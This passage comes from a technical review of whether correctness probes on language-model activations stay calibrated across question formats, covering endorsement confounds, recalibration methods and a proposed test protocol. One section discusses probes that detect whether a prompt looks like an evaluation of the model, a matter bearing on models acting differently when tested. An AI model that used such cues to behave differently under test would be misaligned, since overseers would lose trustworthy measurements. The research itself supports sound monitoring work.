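A preference for particular letters doesn't explain the pattern. After Lu adjusted for the letter and for how likely the model was to write it, endorsement still transferred better than correctness in 15 of the 16 cases. When the arbitrary codes X and Y replaced "yes" and "no", endorsement transferred better in all 16, though four of these results were inconclusive because only 13 of Llama's MMLU answers and four of OLMo's were correct but rejected.

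The correctness directions still contained some information about correctness. In an analysis of the transfers between mathematics and films, Lu used all four groups and compared answers to the same question. With endorsement held fixed, correct answers scored roughly 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations higher than incorrect ones along $W_{\text{correct}}$. With correctness held fixed, endorsed answers scored about 0.7 to 1.4 standard deviations higher than rejected ones. The direction therefore responded to both, but more strongly to endorsement, and the ranking followed endorsement whenever the two conflicted.

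Lu acknowledges several limits to the study. The data contain only confident judgements on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so they don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. A "yes" may reflect familiarity or a habit of agreeing as well as the model's assessment of the answer. The study measured only ranking, used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and did not test nonlinear probes or probes adapted to the new task. Its directions are differences between averages. A logistic probe might separate correctness from endorsement better, because it can give some features negative weight to cancel out others.

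### What endorsement would do to the probabilities

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of about 7,200 trivia questions correctly. When asked to check its answers, it endorsed 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the incorrect ones. Correctness and endorsement therefore differed on about 18% of answers, nearly all of them incorrect answers that the model endorsed.

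A linear probe could already predict that verdict from activations at the line break after the answer, before the model read the request to check. Its AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.958 among wrong answers alone. Answer-token probes often use activations at or near this position.

A probe that read only Gemma's verdict would have to give endorsed answers a probability of 0.82 and rejected answers 0.16 to be calibrated on these questions. Suppose accuracy fell to 45% in another format while Gemma endorsed the same shares of correct and incorrect answers. Only 54% of the endorsed answers would then be correct, but the probe would still give them 0.82. It would be overconfident by 0.28 on these answers, which make up most of the cases, even though its AUROC would be 0.65 in both formats.

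The shares may change, however. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers the experimenters supplied than its own mistakes, even when the supplied answers were plausible. A probe that reads endorsement could therefore look better on supplied option letters than on answers the model generated.

### Two probes that followed the format

The evidence on format comes from probes trained to detect something other than correctness. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to identify three types of reasoning. They took 250 deductive examples from LogiQA 2.0, 250 inductive ones from ARC-Challenge, and 250 abductive ones, which ask for the best explanation of some observations, from αNLI. The probe was 100% accurate at layer 32 of 40.

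Since each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, a probe for the dataset was also 100% accurate. Sahoo and colleagues tried three controls to find out what the probe was using:

- **Option count.** αNLI questions have two options and the others have four. A classifier that saw only this number was 33.3% accurate, which is chance. Sahoo and colleagues take this as evidence that the number of options is easy to exploit, but a classifier that exploited it fully would reach 67%, by recognising every αNLI question and guessing between the other two datasets. The fit probably failed, so this control says little.
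- **Equal option counts.** With only the two four-option datasets, the probe was still almost perfect. It could therefore separate them by something other than the number of options, such as vocabulary or style.
- **Removing format features.** The researchers used a regression to predict each activation vector from the dataset's identity, the number of options and the length of the response, then subtracted the prediction. Accuracy on the remainder fell to about 33.5%.

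The last result is not decisive. Subtracting what the dataset's identity predicts makes the average activation nearly the same for all three datasets. Each dataset represented one type of reasoning, so the subtraction would also erase a genuine difference between those types. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove real signal, and they leave a milder version, which keeps the dataset's identity, to future work. Their experiment shows that the design cannot distinguish format from reasoning, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

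Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a prompt looks like a test of the model, typically by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary user requests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,076 prompts of each kind matched for length. Devbunova then changed the format directly by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite suitable user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

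| Prompts | Flagged as a test, usual training | Flagged as a test, paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe responded to the benchmark layout. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone without that layout had almost no effect. Some rewritten prompts had accidentally included answers, which hid part of the effect. Removing them raised the share flagged as tests from 55–70% to about 94%.

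Paired training used all four kinds of prompt, so the layout no longer revealed the label. The improvement is large, but the probe may have learned to recognise the source of the non-test prompts rather than tests. Those prompts all came from one collection of user chats, and the test set came from the same four sources as the training data. The opening line of an everyday dialogue is also an odd example of a test, and Devbunova calls it a proxy. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses more closely matched pairs, each with the same task in test-like and ordinary wording, but it has only 16 of them.

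### Why format is a risk and not a proven failure

No study has shown that a correctness probe crosses formats by reading the format. In the two demonstrations, the training labels matched the dataset or the layout perfectly, whereas every ordinary set of questions contains both correct and incorrect answers. A correctness probe trained on one format has no format differences to learn from.

The risk that a probe tracks something that accompanies correctness grows when researchers pool datasets with different accuracies. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports a case closer to truth probing, in which a probe trained without truth labels on a mixture of mathematics solutions and political statements separated the examples by dataset. A probe trained with labels performed well on the same mixture, so the shortcut was avoidable.

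Some transfer is also hard for the rival accounts to explain. Bao and colleagues' probes, trained on simple statements with balanced labels, ranked exam and trivia answers above chance. When each question has one correct and one incorrect answer, neither a fixed format nor a question's difficulty would produce this result, though endorsement could. Ying and colleagues found successful transfers but also a reversal, in which a probe trained on one kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of truth. Training on all the domains removed the reversal, much as mixed training did in Jayabahu's game.

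Removing format features harms calibration. In the Mistral example, it would keep the differences between right and wrong answers within each format but erase the average difference between formats. A probe trained on what is left would give both formats an average probability of about 0.625, which is 0.175 too low with options and 0.175 too high without them. A probe has to respond to the format in some way to stay calibrated, so evidence that it does isn't necessarily a sign of a fault.

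### A matched test

Asking the same questions with and without options could show whether a probe reads correctness or something that accompanies it. The comparison would need to follow the earlier rules for fairness, such as restating each answer in a fixed sentence. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) asked five models 220 matched items in both formats, but only to compare benchmark scores. Accuracy on its MMLU items was 9.2 percentage points higher with options.

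The model would write several answers to each question in each format. Researchers would store the activations at the end of each restated answer before asking the model whether the answer was correct, using neutral codes such as X and Y. They would train a probe on one format and apply it unchanged to the other, because refitting it could itself create differences. In one of Jayabahu's comparisons, a refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.08 and a frozen one had 0.99 on the same trials, although both had been perfect on the validation data.

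For each answer, let $s$ be the probe's score before the sigmoid. One could then fit

$$s = \gamma_q + \beta_F f + \beta_C c + \beta_E e,$$

where $\gamma_q$ is a separate constant for each question, $f$ is 1 if the options are visible, $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and $e$ is 1 if the model endorses it. The constants absorb difficulty that is common to both formats. A clearly positive $\beta_C$ among answers in the new format would show that the probe reads something about correctness beyond difficulty and endorsement. A large $\beta_E$ would show that it also reads endorsement, and $\beta_F$ would measure how far the format moves the scores. Repeating the fit with a separate $\beta_C$ for each format would show whether the correctness signal weakens in transfer.

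ECE and the Brier score should come from all the answers, with correct and incorrect ones in their natural proportions.

The main obstacle is finding enough correct answers that the model rejects. Lu had four such answers for OLMo on MMLU, which gives an AUROC near 0.5 a margin of error of about ±0.28. A hundred answers in each of the two conflict groups would reduce it to about ±0.08. At the rate Kumaran and colleagues measured for Gemma, about 1.5% of answers are correct but rejected, so collecting a hundred would require roughly 6,600 answers in each format.

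## How can calibration be restored in a new format?

If a probe still ranks answers well in a new format, researchers can usually correct much of the error in its probabilities by recalibrating on a modest number of graded answers in that format. They fit a function that maps the probe's scores to new probabilities and leave the probe itself unchanged. If the probe ranks answers no better than chance, recalibration can only move its probabilities towards the model's average accuracy. A more informative estimate then requires different features or a new probe.

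### Three standard corrections

Temperature scaling, as described earlier, replaces the probe's probability $\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(z/T)$. Platt scaling fits two constants, $a$ and $b$:

$$p_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(az + b).$$

Researchers usually choose the constants that minimise the cross-entropy on labelled cases. Temperature scaling works for a probe whose high probabilities are too high and whose low ones are too low, but not for one whose probabilities are all too high. Platt scaling can correct the second kind because it can move all the probabilities in the same direction. For the earlier truth probe, whose new data had three wrong answers for every right one, $a = 1$ and $b = -\ln 3$ give the exact correction.

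Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower probability. With the cases sorted by score, it finds the values $g_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - g_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_1 \le g_2 \le \dots \le g_n.$$

The standard algorithm for isotonic regression starts with each grade as its own estimate and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher average. In the ten invented cases used earlier to compare ECE and AUROC, the grades in order of score were 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The algorithm gives the first two cases a probability of 0, the next three 1/3, the next two 1/2 and the last three 1. Isotonic regression can match any rising curve, but here it assigns a probability of 1 from only three cases.

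If a probe no longer ranks correct answers above incorrect ones after the transfer, none of these corrections can restore that ranking. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a strictly increasing correction leaves AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties. On the ten cases above, it raises AUROC from 0.84 to 0.90, but only because it gives equal scores to some wrongly ordered pairs in the data used for the fit.

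A medical example from Mishra and colleagues shows a limit of Platt scaling. On a statistics question about p-values, their probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still rank the wrong answer higher.

The trivia probe that Xi and colleagues moved to MATH-500 is a better candidate for recalibration. Its AUROC there was 0.86, but its ECE was 0.40 because its probabilities were far too low for a model that got 94% of the answers right. Its Brier score was 0.236, whereas a constant forecast of 0.94 would have scored about 0.05. Platt scaling fitted to enough MATH-500 answers should do at least as well as that constant.

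Platt scaling can correct a ranking that is consistently backwards, because a negative $a$ reverses the order of the scores. *RAGScope* (2026) reports such a ranking for a detector of unsupported answers that combines several features. The detector's AUROC was 0.88 when training and test data came from the same sources but 0.22 on one source left out of training. Labels from the new source are needed to tell that the scores should be reversed.

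### The guessing correction

Suppose a probe gives a calibrated probability $p$ on open-ended questions and someone adds four options. If the options allow only blind guessing, the earlier guessing formula gives the new probability:

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}p.$$

The table compares this with a temperature of 2 and with a Platt curve ($a = 0.77$, $b = 0.66$) chosen to pass through the required values at $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.8$.

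| Open-ended probability | Required with four options | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Temperature scaling cannot raise a score of 0.5 to the required 0.625. Platt scaling comes close in the middle of the range, but with a positive slope it maps very low scores to probabilities near 0, when the required probability is at least 0.25. This error matters most on hard questions, where many scores are low.

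A fitted floor avoids this problem. It replaces the guessing rate with a constant $c$ estimated from labelled cases:

$$p' = c + (1-c)p, \qquad c = \frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)(y_i - p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)^2}.$$

The second formula gives the $c$ that minimises the Brier score on those cases. Isotonic regression could also match the curve, but would need more labels to do so reliably. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends a correction of the form $ap + b$ for small labelled samples because it can be more stable than isotonic regression. The guessing correction has this form, with $a = 3/4$ and $b = 1/4$.

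The formula for the opposite direction, from four options to none, is $p = (4p' - 1)/3$. It makes any score below 0.25 negative, so that score would have to be set to 0, and it enlarges errors in the other scores by a third.

The formula accounts only for guessing, but real answer options also raise accuracy in other ways. On MMLU, they raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy so much that the formula would leave a probe's average probability 0.17 too low. Setting the formula's floor to about 0.49 would correct the average, but the floor would then no longer be a measure of guessing.

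Even a floor that is right on average would be wrong for many individual questions, because a correction based only on the probe's score can't distinguish options that give the answer away from options that mislead the model.

### Why a shared correction can make things worse

Pooling formats can hide calibration errors that cancel out. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) tested Laya, a model that reads a text with a list of options and gives each option a probability. On questions with 12 options, its mean confidence was 0.95 but its accuracy was 0.72. On questions with three to five options, it was underconfident by 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) across all questions was only 0.07.

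A single temperature for all questions raised that ECE to 0.17, because the 12-option questions needed less extreme probabilities and the others needed more extreme ones. Separate temperatures for each type of question and range of option counts lowered it to 0.04. The 12-option questions also covered a different subject, so the experiment doesn't show that the number of options caused the difference. Laya is not a probe on a language model, and the questions were synthetic, but opposite corrections could cancel in the same way whenever researchers pool formats.

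*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a similar problem with correcting a language model's own answer scores by shifting them by a constant. The correction worked on new problem structures under the same prompt, but only partly when the prompt's wording changed. The ranking carried over, but the researchers had to re-estimate the constant for each prompt.

### Recalibrating probes on medical questions

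In a September 2026 study, Mishra and colleagues recalibrated probes directly. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to held-out cases from a medical exam and measured ECE on other held-out cases. Each figure below is an average over four models.

| Writing style | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
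| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Platt scaling removed about 60% of the error on average. Isotonic regression did nearly as well on textbook questions but much worse on the other styles, probably because it overfitted the roughly 100 calibration cases. The paper describes splitting the textbook cases and then running the same protocol on every style, so it is unclear whether each style had its own correction.

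The error that remained after Platt scaling is partly noise, because the test sets also had only about 100 cases. If 100 cases are spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe will have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance. The ECE of 0.086 for textbook questions could be almost entirely noise, but the errors before scaling are much too large for that.

These results concern changes in writing style. Mishra and colleagues also moved probes between medical specialties, but for those moves they measured only how well the probes ranked answers. In every style, half of the supplied answers were correct, so the right average probability was always 0.5. Recalibration therefore never had to correct for a change in accuracy or in the guessing rate, as it would when answer options are added or removed.

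The study shows that a probe's scores can shift widely between question styles even when they still rank correct answers above incorrect ones reasonably well. For Llama-3-8B, AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.81 in all four styles, but the best cutoff between correct and incorrect answers was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patient questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial questions. If rewording can move the cutoff that far, researchers should expect to refit the correction when the format changes too.

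### How many graded answers a correction needs

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (August 2026) found that about 50 labelled examples are often enough to greatly improve the calibration of token probabilities in mathematics. They tested five models on three sets of word problems. One of their scores was the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its final answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, isotonic regression with the full calibration set lowered this score's ECE from 0.17 to 0.06 on GSM8K and from 0.62 to 0.06 on the harder GSMHard.

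The correction needed fewer labels on the harder problems. Llama answered 82% of GSM8K problems correctly but only 35% of GSMHard problems, so 50 random answers would include about nine errors on GSM8K and 32 on GSMHard. Those errors are needed to detect overconfidence. By the same reasoning, a correction may need fewer labels for open-ended answers than for multiple-choice ones, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

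When a correction is fitted on only 50 labelled answers, the probe's average confidence can easily be off by several percentage points, because at an accuracy of 35% the measured accuracy has a standard error of 7 points.

No study seems to have measured how many labels it takes to recalibrate a correctness probe in a new format. The closest results measure something else:

| Study | What the researchers corrected or trained | Labels | Result |
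|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Misri | Laya's confidence, with one correction per question group | 10 for temperature, 20 for Platt scaling, 80 for isotonic regression, in each group | Mean ECE over the groups fell by at least 35% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Probe probabilities | About 100 | Platt scaling lowered mean ECE to 0.135 |
| Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer* | New probes trained from scratch | About 128 to 256 | Useful ranking |

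Khan and Misri found that temperature scaling needed the fewest labels, but Platt scaling worked better once labels were plentiful. With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling reached a mean ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling.

Reusing a correction from another task requires fewer new labels but can make calibration worse. When Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Llama's GSM8K answers and applied it to GSMHard, ECE fell by 0.21. When they fitted it on GSMHard and applied it to GSM8K, ECE rose by 0.19, because the correction learned on hard problems lowered the probabilities for easy ones too much. A correction learned on open-ended answers could also lower the probabilities for multiple-choice answers too much.

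Afrin and Shihab compared corrections reused from an old task with corrections fitted to the new one across eight tasks, including multiple-choice, yes/no and free-text questions. They asked language models to state the probability that another model's answer was correct. Platt scaling fitted on the old task had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted to just 16 labels from the new task. The tasks also differed in subject, and each test set had only 24 items, so the results are better evidence for the value of new labels than for the effect of format.

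Without labels from the new format, any correction depends on an assumption. Suppose answers with a given score are right 25% of the time in one format and 75% in another, and the two formats are otherwise identical. A method that uses no labels must give both the same probability, so it will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this. The guessing correction needs no labels only because it assumes that answer options have no effect except to allow guessing.

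Unlabelled questions can help restore calibration when the method's assumptions hold. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) fits a correction to unlabelled prompts from the new setting, using a probe's estimates in place of the missing grades. Refitting the correction on 777 mathematics problems reduced the estimated error for a Llama model by about 0.006, but the result for a Qwen model was inconclusive. Using more prompts reduced the fitting error but did not remove a constant bias in the probe's estimates.

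### Changing the training instead

Recalibration isn't enough when the new format has damaged the ranking. Researchers can then change the training data, the features or the number of probes.

| Remedy | Labels needed | In a format never seen |
|---|---|---|
| One probe trained on several formats | Graded answers in every training format | Ranking may improve, but the average probability can still be wrong |
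| Paired formats in the training set | A grade for each question in every training format | Untested for correctness probes |
| Adapted features | About 20,000 graded answers in Kapoor and colleagues' study | Ranking often survives, but calibration may not |
| One probe per format | A training set for every format | No suitable probe exists |

Some indirect evidence supports training on several formats. Broader training improved the "I know" predictor's ranking and Brier scores on word problems it had not trained on. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on equal shares of the four writing styles, keeping the total number of medical facts the same. Its mean AUROC on the other three styles was 0.06 higher than that of a probe trained only on textbook questions, and its AUROC on textbook questions was at most 0.03 lower.

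Variety may not explain that gain. Averaged over all four styles, the mixed probe had an AUROC of 0.729, and a probe trained only on patient questions had 0.728. Choosing one good training format could therefore work about as well as mixing several. Mishra and colleagues cite research by Obeso and colleagues in which probes trained on long-form answers transferred to short-form questions, but not the reverse.

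Pairing goes further by including the same questions in every format, so that the probe can't use the subject as a clue to the format. Pairing greatly reduced false alarms in Devbunova's probe for test-like prompts. For a correctness probe, each version of a question would need to be graded separately, because the model may get only some of them right.

One can adapt the features by changing the language model's activations, as LoRA with a prompt does, or by choosing measurements that depend less on the training task. Srey and colleagues tried the second approach on seven datasets of short-answer, yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Probes on raw activations were among the best when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but they lost much of their advantage when the format changed. Probes on simpler features, such as the model's ten highest output probabilities, kept more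 of their performance.

More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones. These transfer results don't show that any feature stays calibrated, because they are averages of AUROC and the datasets also differ in subject. Srey and colleagues also applied probes trained on benchmark questions to individual claims in long open-ended texts. The probes still ranked the claims well enough to be competitive with probes trained on a small number of labels from those texts.

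Training a separate probe for each format has the best evidence of good calibration. Xi and colleagues' trivia and MMLU probes had low ECEs, but each needed about 10,000 training questions. A compromise that needs less training data is to keep one probe and fit separate Platt constants for each format, which works only if the probe still ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. With either method, the system must recognise when it has no probe or correction for a format. Khan and Misri's code does not automatically accept any answers from an unfamiliar group of questions.

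### Why multiple-choice transfer is not enough

Calibration gains that carry over between multiple-choice benchmarks may not extend to open-ended questions. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained a small neural network on 10,000 questions about common sense and reading comprehension. They applied it without retraining to four other multiple-choice benchmarks, covering science, sentence completion and mathematics. Across three 7-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose by 14% and ECE fell by 49% on average.

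CORAL runs the language model once for each option and averages the activations over that option's text. The network uses this average to predict the residual $r_j = y_j - p_j$, where $p_j$ is the model's probability for option $j$ and $y_j$ is 1 if the option is correct. CORAL then subtracts the mean prediction, so that the corrections $\tilde r_j$ sum to zero, and computes

$$p'_j = \frac{\max(p_j + \gamma \tilde r_j,\, 0)}{\sum_k \max(p_k + \gamma \tilde r_k,\, 0)},$$

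where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction.

This calculation needs a complete list of options with exactly one correct. An open-ended question has no such list, and every answer the model is likely to write may be wrong. CORAL also often changes which option the model chooses, so its lower ECE does not come from better estimates for the same answers. The benchmarks supplied all the answers, so the experiments never tested whether the network could judge text the model wrote itself. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that CORAL's value for free-form answers is unknown.

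Calibration can also worsen when only the number of options and the difficulty change. Xi and colleagues tested their MMLU probe on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.089. A model they had trained to state the probe's confidence in words had a lower ECE of 0.057, but it too had seen only multiple-choice questions in that experiment.

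### A test protocol

A good test would measure the loss from a change of format and then find the cheapest correction that repairs it:

1. Choose questions that make sense without options, and have the model answer each one in multiple-choice, true/false and open-ended form. In the true/false version, propose equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers and grade the model's verdict. Use one rule for judging whether an answer means the same as the reference.
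2. Divide the data by question into training, calibration and test sets. Every version of a question must go into the same set, or the probe could recognise a test question from its training version.
3. Train one probe per format, with the same layer and an equivalent token position. Apply each probe unchanged to all three formats, which gives three same-format results and six transfers.
4. Train another probe on each pair of formats and test it on the third. This measures what happens in a format never seen.
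5. Recalibrate each transferred probe in the ways listed below, and repeat the fits with different random samples of labels.

| Version | Graded answers from the new format | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged probe | None | The raw loss of calibration |
| Guessing correction | None | How much of the loss guessing explains |
| Correction from the old format | None | Whether a correction carries over |
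| New temperature, Platt, floor and isotonic corrections | 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 | How many labels a repair needs |
| New probe | The same numbers | Whether the old probe is worth keeping |

For every version, researchers should report ECE and the Brier score before and after recalibration, AUROC, and the model's accuracy in each format. Comparing the mean probability with the accuracy would show whether the probabilities are too high or too low on average. A constant forecast equal to the accuracy in the new format gives a baseline for the Brier score. If the model answers each question several times, researchers should also report the within-question AUROC.

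Each result also needs a confidence interval, which researchers can compute by resampling whole questions, with all their versions and answers, and refitting the correction each time so that the interval includes uncertainty about the correction. For ECE, they should also simulate outcomes from the probe's probabilities to estimate the error that a perfectly calibrated probe would show by chance. In Khan and Misri's simulations, 95% of these errors were below about 0.05 for a group of 681 questions and below 0.20 for a group of 25. With 2,000 test questions per format, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about 0.01, small enough to detect the shifts of 0.15 or more that earlier comparisons suggest.
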